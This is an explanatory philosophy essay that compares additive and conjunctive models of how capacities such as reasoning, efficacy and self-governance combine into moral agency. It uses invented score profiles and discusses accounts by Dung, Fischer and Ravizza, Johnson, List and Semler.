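# Adding Up or Requiring Every Part: How Dimensions of Agency Combine into Moral Agency

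## The capacities to be combined, and why the rule matters

Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be morally responsible for what one does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example of moral agents, and most philosophers think very young children and non-human animals lack this capacity.

Moral agency seems to need several abilities at once. An agent has to be able to reason and to act on its reasoning. It also has to treat moral considerations as reasons, and to follow them when something else is more tempting. Philosophers disagree about which abilities belong on the list, but whichever do, there is still the question of how they combine.

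On an additive model, moral agency depends on a weighted sum of how much a being has of each ability. A strength in one can then make up for a weakness in another, the way a good mark in one exam can raise a student's average. On a conjunctive model, a being needs enough of every ability, just as a person has to pass the eyesight test to get a driving licence, however well they drive.

The choice between these models makes little practical difference for a healthy adult, who has enough of every ability. It starts to matter when an agent is strong in some abilities and weak in others. This happens in some human conditions and in language-model agents, which are large language models connected to tools and memory so that they can carry out multi-step tasks.

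A dimension is a single capacity relevant to agency, on which beings can score higher or lower. A profile is a being's full set of scores before anyone combines them.

### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral patient is a being that matters morally for its own sake, whether or not it is a moral agent. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines such a being as one that others can wrong. If a dog's suffering is bad for the dog's own sake, then someone who kicks the dog wrongs the dog and not only its owner.

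Dogs and newborn babies are moral patients without being moral agents. No familiar creature is a moral agent without being a moral patient, but the definitions allow for one. A machine that acted for moral reasons and felt nothing might be answerable for its conduct without having any interests that others could harm.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine is possible. Symons and Abumusab (2024) report in *Social Agency for Artifacts* that some, including Véliz, make consciousness a condition of moral agency. Even so, moral agency and moral patiency have different grounds. On the dominant view, a being is a moral patient because it can have pleasant and unpleasant experiences, as people and many animals can. An account of moral agency has to identify what people do not share with those animals, a contrast that also guides the argument of *Artificial Persons* (2026).

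### Having a capacity and using it

Judging someone responsible for an act means crediting them with certain capacities and seeing the act as the result of exercising those capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates these two parts. Having the capacities makes someone a responsible agent in general, but whether they are to blame for a particular broken window or lie depends on what happened on that occasion.

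The 2004 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces back to Aristotle the distinction between being a moral agent and being responsible for a particular act. He held that only a being with a capacity for decision could be a moral agent, where a decision is a desire that comes out of deliberation and expresses the agent's idea of what is good. Praise or blame for a particular act also required that the act originate in the agent and that the agent know what he was doing.

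Suppose an adult flips a light switch and, because of a fault nobody could have known about, sets off an explosion. She has an excuse because she had no reason to expect it, but she is still a responsible agent, and people will go on expecting due care from her. If a two-year-old flips the same switch, we don't need to ask what he knew, because nobody could reasonably demand better of him. Philosophers following Gary Watson call this an exemption.

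The question of how capacities combine is about exemptions, or who is a moral agent at all. The scores in a profile therefore represent what a being can do, not what it did on a given day. A person who reasons carelessly one afternoon has not lost any of her capacity to reason.

In practice, though, people infer capacities from performance, and this inference is less reliable for some beings than for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that while competence commonly explains good performance in humans, a language model's good answers about moral scenarios do not establish that it has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them. A language model's score on a moral dimension therefore has a wider margin of error than a person's.

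### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes five dimensions of agency in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, one of the more careful attempts to lay them out. He is chiefly concerned with artificial systems.

*Goal-directedness* is the most basic capacity. A system is goal-directed in a minimal sense when it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them when something disturbs them. It meets this standard if describing it as having goals helps an observer to predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid noxious substances, while a pocket calculator does not because it has no state that it keeps seeking out. In the most demanding form, a system calculates the expected value of its possible actions from separate representations of what each action leads to and how good that outcome would be. Habit requires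 only stored information that a given action tends to have good results.

*Autonomy* begins with the ability to start acting unprompted, and it increases as the system relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without an intermediary. *Planning* is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time, which requires a learned sense that something can be worth getting only for what it leads to.

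*Intentionality* is acting for reasons in the demanding sense. Dung proposes that an agent has it if the agent has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether an agent could have it in other ways.

Minimal goal-directedness must be present before any other dimension of agency counts. Dung argues that a system with no goals scores zero on every dimension and is not an agent, because independence from outside control has no point without goals of one's own to pursue. His example is a robot that picks its movements entirely at random. It has neither autonomy nor efficacy, though it might appear to have both because nobody is steering it and it knocks things over.

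Once a being meets the requirement on the one necessary dimension, the other four are conceptually independent, so it can score high on any of them and low on the rest. Dung mentions people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. He counts them as agents who lack efficacy but score high on every other dimension.

This independence complicates the ordinary claim that one system has "more agency" than another. Often a speaker means one particular dimension and should name it. Dung argues that, taken literally, the claim is true when system x is at least equal to system y on every dimension and higher on at least one (xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every dimension i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for some i). This comparison needs no weights, so nobody has to decide whether planning counts for more than efficacy, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

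### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

A second list, made for a different purpose, makes it easy to see how often that happens. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) drew it up in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* to help regulators and developers match oversight to the kind of system in front of them. Their dimensions are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which is the range of tasks and settings in which a system works well. Each runs from level 0 to level 5. They grade four systems, some of them now old, and give each a profile of grades without adding them into a total.

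| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung's literal test, applied to these grades, ranks only three of the six pairs. It places Claude 3.5 Sonnet above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo above AlphaGo. The other three pairs are unranked. For example, Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it can only drive. A single ranking of all four systems requires a rule for trading one dimension against another.

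Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do use such a rule within one of their dimensions. They set a system's efficacy level from how much it can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. A system with constrained powers in the physical world gets level 3, and so does one with intermediate powers that acts only through human intermediaries. The more consequential setting compensates for the weaker powers, as it would under an additive rule. But a system that can only observe gets level 0 in every setting, so some power to change the environment is a strict requirement. They offer these levels as rough guidance and say the weightings may need adjusting. Still, their scale shows that someone combining just two factors for a practical purpose may want to add them up in one part of the scale and impose a strict requirement in another.

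### From agency to moral agency

Neither list gives conditions for moral agency. Dung sets moral agency aside as a specific form of agency that involves acting on moral reasons, which agency in general does not require. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have mental states like a human's. Dung counts a bacterium as a minimal agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a self-driving car a strong agency profile, but neither result makes the bacterium or the car a candidate for blame.

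The claim that agency comes in degrees also does not settle whether moral agency does. Symons and Abumusab argue that a single sharp line between agents and non-agents gets in the way of thinking about artificial systems. For instance, a car's anti-lock brakes make adjustments too fast for any driver, and it is useful to describe this as a narrow kind of agency. But Symons and Abumusab take no position on whether *moral* agency needs a line. One can hold that agency diminishes gradually down to the sponge larva and still think that responsibility requires a definite minimum of something.

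In both lists, "autonomy" means roughly that a system can operate without someone directing it. It is easily confused with self-governance, the capacity to hold one's conduct to standards one accepts. A car that drives across a city unsupervised has a good deal of autonomy, but that alone gives it no self-governance. The closest thing to self-governance in Dung's list is the top of the intentionality dimension, where a being reflects on its reasons and approves or rejects them.

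Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven basic capacities, including representation, learning and autonomy. They place self-regulation in light of norms in a further group that only more sophisticated agents have.

Lists aimed at morality look different. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) lists moral reasoning, intentionality and reflective capacities, and argues that each is necessary for a being to have a morality of its own. Efficacy is not on the list. The list already includes a rule of combination, since calling each entry necessary means adopting the conjunctive model.

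### Two invented profiles

A numerical example shows how much depends on that choice. The two profiles below are invented, and no existing instrument could produce such scores. Each covers five dimensions, scored from 0 to 1. Reasoning, efficacy and planning are dimensions of agency in general. Responsiveness to moral reasons and self-governance are included because the subject is moral agency.

| Dimension | Profile A | Profile B |
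|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Efficacy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Planning | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Self-governance | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Average** | **0.61** | **0.46** |
| **Lowest score** | **0.20** | **0.40** |

A middling score on responsiveness to moral reasons need not rule out responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account, the best known of those based on responsiveness, requires only an intelligible pattern of receptivity to reasons, including a range of moral reasons, so an agent can miss some good reasons and still be responsible.

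Dung's literal test does not rank A and B, because A is ahead on reasoning, efficacy and planning, while B is ahead on the two moral dimensions. Ranking them therefore requires a rule for combining the dimensions.

Under the additive model, with equal weights and a threshold of 0.60 (the lowest combined score that passes), A passes and B fails. A's scores sum to 3.05, for an average of 0.61, and B's sum to 2.30, for an average of 0.46. A's average is higher because its leads on the first three dimensions total 1.05, while B's leads on the other two total only 0.30.

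Suppose a floor replaces the average, so that a moral agent must score at least 0.35 on each of the five dimensions. B passes because its lowest score is 0.40. A fails because it scores 0.20 on self-governance, and its 0.95 on reasoning can't make up for that. B is now the moral agent instead of A, although neither profile's scores have changed.

The reversal holds across a range of cut-offs. Any threshold above 0.46 and up to 0.61 admits A and excludes B, and any floor above 0.20 and up to 0.40 admits B and excludes A. Outside those ranges the reversal disappears, since a threshold of 0.45 would admit both profiles and a floor of 0.45 would exclude both. Requiring both the 0.60 average and the 0.35 floor would also exclude both. The comparison assumes equal weights, and other rules fall between a plain average and a floor on every dimension.

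We can't tell from the arithmetic which of these results to believe. A defender of the sum can point out that B is mediocre at everything, and ask why B should have to answer for its conduct when A, which is much more able, does not. A defender of the floor will reply that A can barely hold itself to any standard, so its brilliant reasoning doesn't control what it does.

Both rules also need a justification for their numbers. The values 0.60 and 0.35 can go unexplained in an invented example, but a theory of moral agency must give reasons for the values it uses. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that theories of moral status must likewise justify both the property they choose and how much of it a being needs. This leaves the questions of which rule is right and what could show it.

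## The additive model: capacities as a weighted sum

The additive model turns a profile into a single number:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a being's score on one dimension, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight of that dimension. The weights add up to 1, so S also lies between 0 and 1. The score of 0.61 for Profile A, the invented strong reasoner with little self-governance, comes from this formula with five equal weights of 0.20.

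The ratio of two weights is the rate at which one capacity can substitute for another. Suppose reasoning has a weight of 0.30 and self-governance a weight of 0.10. A being that loses 0.10 of its reasoning loses 0.03 of its total, and it needs another 0.30 of self-governance to make up the loss. The rate stays at three to one whatever the being scores on these or any other dimensions. Accepting the additive model therefore means accepting that capacities substitute for one another at constant rates, as well as that several of them contribute to moral agency.

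People commonly use one capacity to compensate for weakness in another. A man who can't trust himself with money may plan well enough to leave his cards at home, and someone who reads faces badly may work out by reasoning that a colleague is upset. A sceptic can answer that the man who leaves his cards at home is governing himself through planning, so his score on self-governance was never very low. The additive model requires that planning can make up for self-governance that is still missing, and examples like these don't show that it can.

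### Degrees of responsibility

The idea that responsibility comes in degrees gives the model some support. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe two people who each promise to collect a friend from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia has been having bouts of depression and couldn't get herself off the couch, while Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film. Both are responsible, but Thomas seems more responsible.

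To explain this, Coates and Swenson extend Fischer and Ravizza's account, which requires both receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. For reactivity, Fischer and Ravizza require only that the agent's way of deciding would respond to a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Marcia meets this requirement, since she would have left her flat for a million dollars or to escape a fire, and so does Thomas. They differ in how much the situation would have had to change to get them up. A slightly worse television schedule might have been enough for Thomas, while Marcia would have needed something like the fire. On Coates and Swenson's account, an agent is more responsible the smaller the change needed for them to act otherwise.

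Receptivity varies as well. In an example from Coates and Swenson, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store, and either would have backed out if they had noticed a security camera. Coates and Swenson therefore treat them as equally reactive for the sake of the example. In their view, Alexandra is less to blame because she grasps a narrower range of moral reasons, and does so less consistently. In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) likewise makes praise and blame depend partly on how difficult an act is and how much the agent sacrifices.

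But Coates and Swenson's account is not a sum, because an agent needs enough of both receptivity and reactivity to be responsible at all. Above that minimum, more of either makes an agent more responsible, but the account does not specify how much of one makes up for having less of the other. So it does not settle whether someone who sees her reasons clearly but can barely act on them is more responsible than someone who readily acts on the few reasons he sees.

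An agent's history also matters. A racist may have dulled his sense of other people's claims through years of hateful choices he made while he could still see those claims well enough. Coates and Swenson do not think this loss substantially reduces his responsibility, although it would lower the sum of his present scores.

These are also degrees of responsibility for a particular act, not degrees of moral agency. Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as all-or-nothing and only blameworthiness as a matter of degree. Someone could agree that Thomas deserves more blame than Marcia and still hold that they are moral agents to the same extent.

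Baďurová (2024), in *Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that moral agency itself comes in degrees and in different kinds. On her view, people can sensibly call a dog guilty when it steals a sandwich, though its agency is probably at a lower level than a human's. Some adults are also more developed moral agents than others. She gives no formula for combining the capacities involved, and she says general intelligence depends on how well skills cohere, not on how many there are, which points away from a sum.

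### Wallach and Allen's two axes

Machine ethics provides a second source of support. According to an article in the magazine Yale Scientific, the ethicist Wendell Wallach places all technology on a continuum of moral agency with two dimensions. Autonomy is what the technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity is the range of inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of each because it registers temperature and can turn on a furnace. Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen mark stages on this continuum, from operational morality, which designers build in, through functional morality to responsible moral agency.

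On this view, a machine's moral agency grows as its autonomy and sensitivity grow. A weighted sum behaves that way, but so do other rules. Suppose one machine scores 0.9 on autonomy and 0.1 on sensitivity, and another scores 0.5 on both. An equally weighted average gives both machines 0.5, multiplying the scores gives 0.09 and 0.25, and taking the lower score gives 0.1 and 0.5. Under all three rules, raising both scores raises moral agency, so the continuum is no reason to prefer the sum.

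Something can come in degrees without being an average of its parts. The strength of a chain, for example, comes in degrees but depends on the weakest link. None of these writers proposes a weighted sum for moral agency, although Hendrycks and colleagues do average scores to measure the general intelligence of AI systems.

*Discrete dimension accessibility in multidimensional concepts* starts from earlier studies that found people combine defining features additively when they sort artefacts, and presumably social categories, but not when they sort biological ones. If "moral agent" works like a social category, people may apply it by an additive rule, though that rule may not be the correct one.

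### Scales that can be added

Adding scores makes sense only if the gap between 0.4 and 0.5 on a dimension is the same size as the gap between 0.8 and 0.9. Hedden and Nebel (2024) describe the relevant kinds of scale in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, the sizes of differences can also be compared. A ratio scale, such as mass, also has a true zero, so one thing can have twice as much as another. A weighted sum needs at least interval scales.

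Profiles A and B show what happens without them. If the scores mean nothing beyond their order, we can shrink A's leads on reasoning, efficacy and planning as long as A stays ahead. Lowering A's scores to 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45, against B's 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40, drops A's average to 0.43 while B's stays at 0.46. The ranking reverses even though the order on every dimension is unchanged.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels from 0 to 5 have the same problem. Their grades add up to 14 for the Waymo car and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these totals are meaningful only if a step from level 1 to level 2 is worth as much as a step from level 3 to level 4.

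Ordinal scores don't leave much room for any other rule either. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voters' preferences, with dimensions in place of voters. If the scores on each dimension are merely ordinal, scores can't be compared across dimensions, and there are at least three beings to rank, then no rule can meet four conditions at once: it produces a complete and consistent ranking from any set of scores, it ranks x above y whenever x is higher on every dimension, its ranking of x against y depends only on the scores of x and y, and no single dimension settles the ranking regardless of the others. For instance, ranking one being above another when it scores higher on more dimensions can put x above y, y above z and z above x. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the most attractive ways out are to accept rankings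 that are incomplete or inconsistent, or to assume that the scores carry more than ordinal information. A defender of the additive model has to assume that the scores carry more.

A weighted sum assumes that each capacity can be measured on a scale with equal intervals, which is a lot to assume for moral agency. Planning might be measured by how many steps ahead a being can work, which would give a ratio scale. Responsiveness to moral reasons looks much less measurable. In Coates and Swenson's account, it depends on how close one possible situation is to another, which they say must be judged holistically, not by mechanically counting similarities. Such judgments might support an order, but they hardly support equal intervals.

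Dimensions measured on different kinds of scale raise a further difficulty. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which assumes that scores cannot be compared between groups of dimensions with different kinds of scale. Under conditions much like Arrow's, plus a requirement that tiny changes in scores not overturn a ranking, one group alone must determine the whole ranking. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* reaches the related conclusion that whether there are attractive rules for combining the dimensions of a person's welfare depends on how measurable and comparable those dimensions are.

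Hedden and Nebel don't conclude that overall judgments are impossible, because they think the theorem rests on too restrictive a view of how measurement limits the choice of rule. But they say it seems nonsensical to compare how courageous a person is with how honest she is. If they are right, that also counts against a fixed rate of exchange between reasoning and self-governance.

### Trade-offs that hold steady

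In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey set out conjoint measurement, a way to construct scales on which factors add without first measuring each factor on an interval scale. It starts from judgments about which combinations of factors rank above others. If those judgments satisfy certain consistency conditions, they determine the scales. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's work on decisions with several objectives uses a related condition, preferential independence, which requires that the trade-off between any two dimensions not depend on the levels of the others.

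Moral agency seems to fail this condition. Two beings could differ only in reasoning, with neither having any moral concepts. The better reasoner would be a more capable amoral being, but she doesn't seem to be more of a moral agent. If both had a normal grasp of moral reasons, the better reasoner would understand more about how her actions affect other people, which plausibly would make her more of a moral agent. No additive rule can give both results, even if it rescales the scores before adding them, because extra reasoning that adds nothing in the first case must also add nothing in the second.

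A defender of the additive model can deny the first judgment by arguing that the amoral reasoner already has much of what a moral agent needs, so she is closer to being one than a dull amoral being is. But being closer to moral agency is not the same as having more of it. A student who has passed four of the five exams required for a degree is closer to graduating than one who has passed three, though neither has a degree. For this reply to work, the defender has to show that moral agency increases with each added capacity, rather than being a status gained only when all the requirements are met.

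### Choosing the weights

Even if all these requirements hold, someone still has to choose the weights. Equal weights are not a neutral choice, because A's average then depends on how the list divides the same capacities. If the list splits reasoning into two dimensions, and A scores 0.95 on both, its average over the six dimensions rises from 0.61 to 0.67. If the list splits self-governance instead, and A scores 0.20 on both halves, its average falls to 0.54.

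The next table raises the weight on self-governance and shares the remaining weight equally among the other four dimensions.

| Weight on self-governance | Weight on each other dimension | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.6100 | 0.4600 |
| 22% | 19.5% | 0.5998 | 0.4585 |
| 40% | 15% | 0.5075 | 0.4450 |
| 55% | 11.25% | 0.4306 | 0.4338 |

With the 0.60 threshold, A stops being a moral agent once self-governance weighs 22% instead of 20%, and nobody could defend a weight to that precision. A's lead over B is much less sensitive to this weight. It lasts until self-governance weighs more than about 54%, the point at which 0.10 of self-governance counts as much as 0.475 of reasoning. B stays below 0.60 under any weights because its highest score on any capacity is 0.50.

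D'Ambrosio and Hedden handle such cases by allowing that a context may leave several ways of combining dimensions admissible. A statement is then determinately true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose every weight on self-governance from 15% to 30% is admissible. Then it is determinately true that A ranks above B, but "A is a moral agent" is neither determinately true nor determinately false, since A's total falls from 0.64 to 0.56 across that range. This indeterminacy is acceptable if the additive model is used only to compare agents, but it is more of a problem if someone has to decide whether A should answer for what it did.

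### A superb reasoner with no moral concepts

The most serious objection is that a sum lets high scores on some dimensions make up for a complete lack of others. A being could score perfectly on reasoning, efficacy and planning but zero on both moral dimensions, so that it can't recognise a moral reason and holds itself to no standards. With equal weights its average is 0.60, so it qualifies as a moral agent and ranks well above B. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes the same objection to averaging scores for general intelligence, where GPT-5, a 2025 model, got 58% despite a zero for storing long-term memories.

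The simplest reply is to give moral responsiveness a heavy weight. The weights add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.60, any dimension that weighs more than 0.40 becomes necessary, since the others together can't reach 0.60. But at most two dimensions can weigh that much, and anyone who sets the weights this way concedes that some capacities are necessary.

Another reply is that capacities may have diminishing returns. For example, going from poor to competent reasoning may matter more for moral agency than going from excellent to superb. The additive model can allow for this by rescaling the scores before adding them, such as by taking square roots. The amoral specialist still averages 0.60, but B now gets 0.68 and A gets 0.76, so a threshold of 0.65 excludes the specialist and includes both A and B. However, square roots also give a lot of weight to very small amounts of a capacity. If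 the specialist scores just 0.05 on each moral dimension, its average rises to 0.69, above both the threshold and B.

Capping each contribution works better. If any score above 0.50 counts as 0.50, the specialist's average falls to 0.30, A's falls to 0.42 and B's stays at 0.46. With a threshold of 0.45, no being with a zero on any dimension can qualify, because its average can't exceed 0.40. The cap also puts B ahead of A, since A's brilliant reasoning no longer counts for more than B's ordinary reasoning. But if the cap and the threshold are both 0.35, a being must score at least 0.35 on every dimension to qualify. That is the same floor that admitted B and excluded A, so the additive model becomes the conjunctive one when the cap is as low as the threshold.

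The defender could instead justify the weights by what each capacity does, which is a better basis than stipulation. Reasoning matters to moral agency because it helps an agent see what she owes to others and work out how to do it, so its weight should reflect how much it helps. But reasoning gives no such help to a being that recognises no moral reasons, so on this justification its weight for that being should be zero. The weight of reasoning then depends on the being's score for moral responsiveness, whereas a weighted sum needs the same weights for every being.

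## The conjunctive model: every capacity is necessary

The conjunctive model has no weights. Each dimension has its own floor, and a being is a moral agent if it reaches all of the floors and not otherwise:

s₁ ≥ f₁ and s₂ ≥ f₂ and … and sₙ ≥ fₙ

Each s is a score, as before, and each f is a floor. The example with the invented profiles A and B used a floor of 0.35 on all five dimensions, but the floors can differ between dimensions.

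This rule needs much less from the measurements than a weighted sum does. It only checks whether each score reaches the floor for its dimension, which depends on order alone. For example, squaring every self-governance score and the floor changes the gaps between beings but not their order. A's 0.20 becomes 0.04, the floor of 0.35 becomes about 0.12, and A still fails. We could stretch the reasoning scale in a different way without affecting the result. Nobody has to decide how much reasoning is worth a given amount of self-governance.

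The conjunctive rule gives up ranking beings by degree of moral agency. Two beings that reach the minimum on every dimension count equally as moral agents, even if one scores higher on all of them. The rule therefore avoids the theorem D'Ambrosio and Hedden adapt from Arrow, because one of the theorem's conditions is that a being that scores higher on every dimension must rank higher. Treating a being's lowest score as its degree of moral agency would restore a ranking, but finding the lowest score would again require a common scale for comparing scores across dimensions.

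How finely the list divides a capacity also matters less under the conjunctive model. Listing reasoning twice raised A's average from 0.61 to 0.67, but here A passes on reasoning twice and still fails on self-governance.

### Accounts that have this form

Philosophers rarely write the rule as a formula, but many of their accounts follow it. In the most familiar example, an agent must have both control and knowledge to be responsible for an act. The woman who set off an explosion by flipping a light switch had full control of her hand but no way of knowing about the fault, and more control would not have made her more blameworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats knowledge as a necessary condition of this kind. Accounts of what makes a being a responsible agent in general often have the same structure.

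The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma reports a general view that two capacities are necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man hasn't freely chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into four abilities. The agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic moral principles, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases. A man who knows that killing is wrong would still lack this capacity if he could not see that pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger had anything to do with killing.

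In 2006 two writers applied lists of this kind to machines and reached opposite conclusions. Johnson, in *Computer systems*, starts from five conditions that philosophers usually set for behaviour to count as action: the agent has mental states, including an intending to act; there is an outward bodily event; the mental states cause it; it has an effect; and the effect falls on someone who can be harmed or helped. Johnson grants that computers plausibly meet the last four, since their internal states cause their outputs, and an output can switch off a life-support machine. But she argues that they fail the first, which she calls the "kingpin", because they have no mental states, or at least no intending to act, which she thinks comes from freedom.

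An entity that met four of the five conditions would have an equally weighted average of 0.80, well above the 0.60 threshold, but Johnson would still not count it as a moral agent. She says that computers are closer to being moral agents than natural objects are, and that their effects make them part of the moral world, but neither is enough to make them moral agents.

*When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins, 2006) also sets three requirements that must all be met. A robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, its behaviour must be impossible to explain without ascribing to it some predisposition or intention to do good or harm, and it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of responsibility to some other moral agent. Sullins thinks robots can meet all three in certain circumstances. He and Johnson both use the conjunctive rule, but they disagree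 because she requires actual mental states, while he accepts behaviour that people can't explain without ascribing such states.

Johnson's argument is also weakest at the condition it relies on most. She says we have no way of knowing whether a computer's non-deterministic behaviour resembles human freedom. This is a reason to doubt that computers are moral agents, but it doesn't support her conclusion that they never can be.

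*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) applies the same kind of rule to organisations, with conditions that build on List's work with Philip Pettit. To be fit to be held responsible, an entity must be able to judge right and wrong and be guided by those judgments. It must also have the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to that information, and the freedom and control to make them. List discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the operating company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

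On List's account, the company is responsible for the deaths only if it meets all three conditions. Neither the size of the harm nor the lack of another culprit is one of them, so List rejects the inference that the company must be responsible because otherwise nobody would be. He argues that a suitably organised company could meet all three, whereas a random crowd whose uncoordinated movements cause a stampede would probably meet none.

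Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, discusses four capacities that belong specifically to moral agency:

- *Action* is doing things because of one's beliefs, desires and intentions.
- *Moral concept possession* is the ability to use concepts such as wrongness accurately, which toddlers lack.
- *Responsiveness to moral reasons* is the ability to notice morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons, and adjust one's decisions accordingly.
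- *Moral understanding* is a grasp of why those reasons count. Someone who followed a moral rulebook could respond to the right reasons without having it.

Semler treats all four as necessary. Dung, by contrast, makes only minimal goal-directedness necessary for agency in general.

### Different floors for different capacities

A conjunctive account can require more of one capacity than of another. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, argue that responsibility requires more than weak responsiveness to reasons but less than strong responsiveness. They settle on a moderate form, which sets a higher standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) summarises the two requirements as regular receptivity and weak reactivity.

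Calling one floor higher than another seems to require a common scale, which the conjunctive model was supposed to avoid. Fischer and Ravizza can make the comparison because both of their requirements concern possible situations. An agent must recognize reasons in many of them but react to reasons in at least one. Reasoning and self-governance may have no common scale, in which case it may be meaningless to say that one has a higher floor. The conjunctive rule works either way because it doesn't compare the floors.

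The requirement of only weak reactivity is controversial. It assumes that reactivity is a single capacity, so that someone who can act on one reason can act on others. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) disputes this, arguing from psychopathy that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two sub-systems. Alfred Mele argues that weak reactivity is an inadequate condition. Marcia meets it because she would have left her flat if there had been a fire. Someone who could have left only because of a fire would meet it too, and it is hard to believe that this person had enough control to be responsible for staying at home. A stricter requirement would exempt some people whom Fischer and Ravizza hold responsible.

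### Why a surplus can't supply a missing step

The main argument for the conjunctive model starts from what acting for a moral reason involves:

1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, a being has to recognise the reason, be moved by it and act on it.
3. A surplus at one of these steps does not supply another step that is missing.
4. So a being that cannot perform one of the steps cannot act for moral reasons, and is not a moral agent, however well it performs the others.

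Semler gives the example of Aleks, who is choosing between two ways home. The short way would injure a bystander, and the long way would hurt nobody. If Aleks doesn't see the injury as a reason against the short way, more willpower won't help, because he sees no reason to use it. If he sees the reason but isn't motivated by it, seeing the injury more clearly won't help either. If he sees the reason and wants to avoid the injury but can't control which way he walks, the injury happens anyway.

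A defender of the additive model should attack the third premise, since people do make up for weaknesses, as the bad reader of faces does by reasoning. Semler allows for this and suggests that a being without consciousness might have to rely more on other ways of noticing what matters morally. But a being that performs the same step in a different way is not missing that step.

This reply could become empty if defenders of the conjunctive model used it for every apparent case of compensation, so there must be cases where a substitute fails. One is a clever reasoner with no grasp of wrongness who works out which acts other people condemn and avoids them to stay out of trouble. She may behave as well as Aleks does at his best. But she takes the long way home because she would otherwise get into trouble, not because someone would get hurt, so her reasoning has not supplied the missing recognition.

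The argument shows that no step can be missing altogether, but not how much of each a being needs. It counts against the equally weighted sum, which let a being with no moral capacities score 0.60. It does not count against multiplying the scores, because a product is also zero when any score is zero. Multiplying still lets high scores make up for low ones, as long as none is zero.

Second, the argument covers only capacities that are steps in acting for a moral reason. Acting on a reason takes some efficacy, but very little, since a person with locked-in syndrome can still tell the truth or lie. Long-range planning isn't one of the steps, so anyone who wants to require a minimum level of it needs a separate argument.

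### Part of moral agency, or only its usual cause

The uncontroversial examples of moral agents are all ordinary adult humans, so any feature these humans share will accompany moral agency in every clear case. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) warns against treating features as necessary for moral agency in general when they are only sufficient for it in humans or only tend to occur alongside it. Having two eyes is easy to rule out as a condition because some moral agents don't have two eyes, but a feature that every human moral agent has is harder to assess.

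Oxygen is causally necessary for moral agency in humans, because a person without it soon loses the capacity to reason. But we can coherently describe a being that doesn't breathe and still recognises moral reasons, is moved by them and acts on them, so oxygen is not part of what moral agency is. The ability to recognise moral reasons is a constitutive condition, because it is contradictory to describe a being that acts for moral reasons but can't recognise any. Only constitutive conditions belong on a list meant to apply to every possible being.

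The results are less clear when people disagree about what responsibility is. Himma thinks that both of his conditions presuppose consciousness, partly because praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel states such as pride and shame. Semler agrees that praise meant to make someone happy would be out of place for a being that can't feel happy. But she thinks the being could still deserve credit if it helped a stranger because that was the right thing to do. Semler acknowledges that this answer won't persuade philosophers who explain responsibility largely through emotions. For them, the ability to feel may be part of being responsible, and imagining an unfeeling moral agent can't settle whether they are right.

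### Taking consciousness off the list

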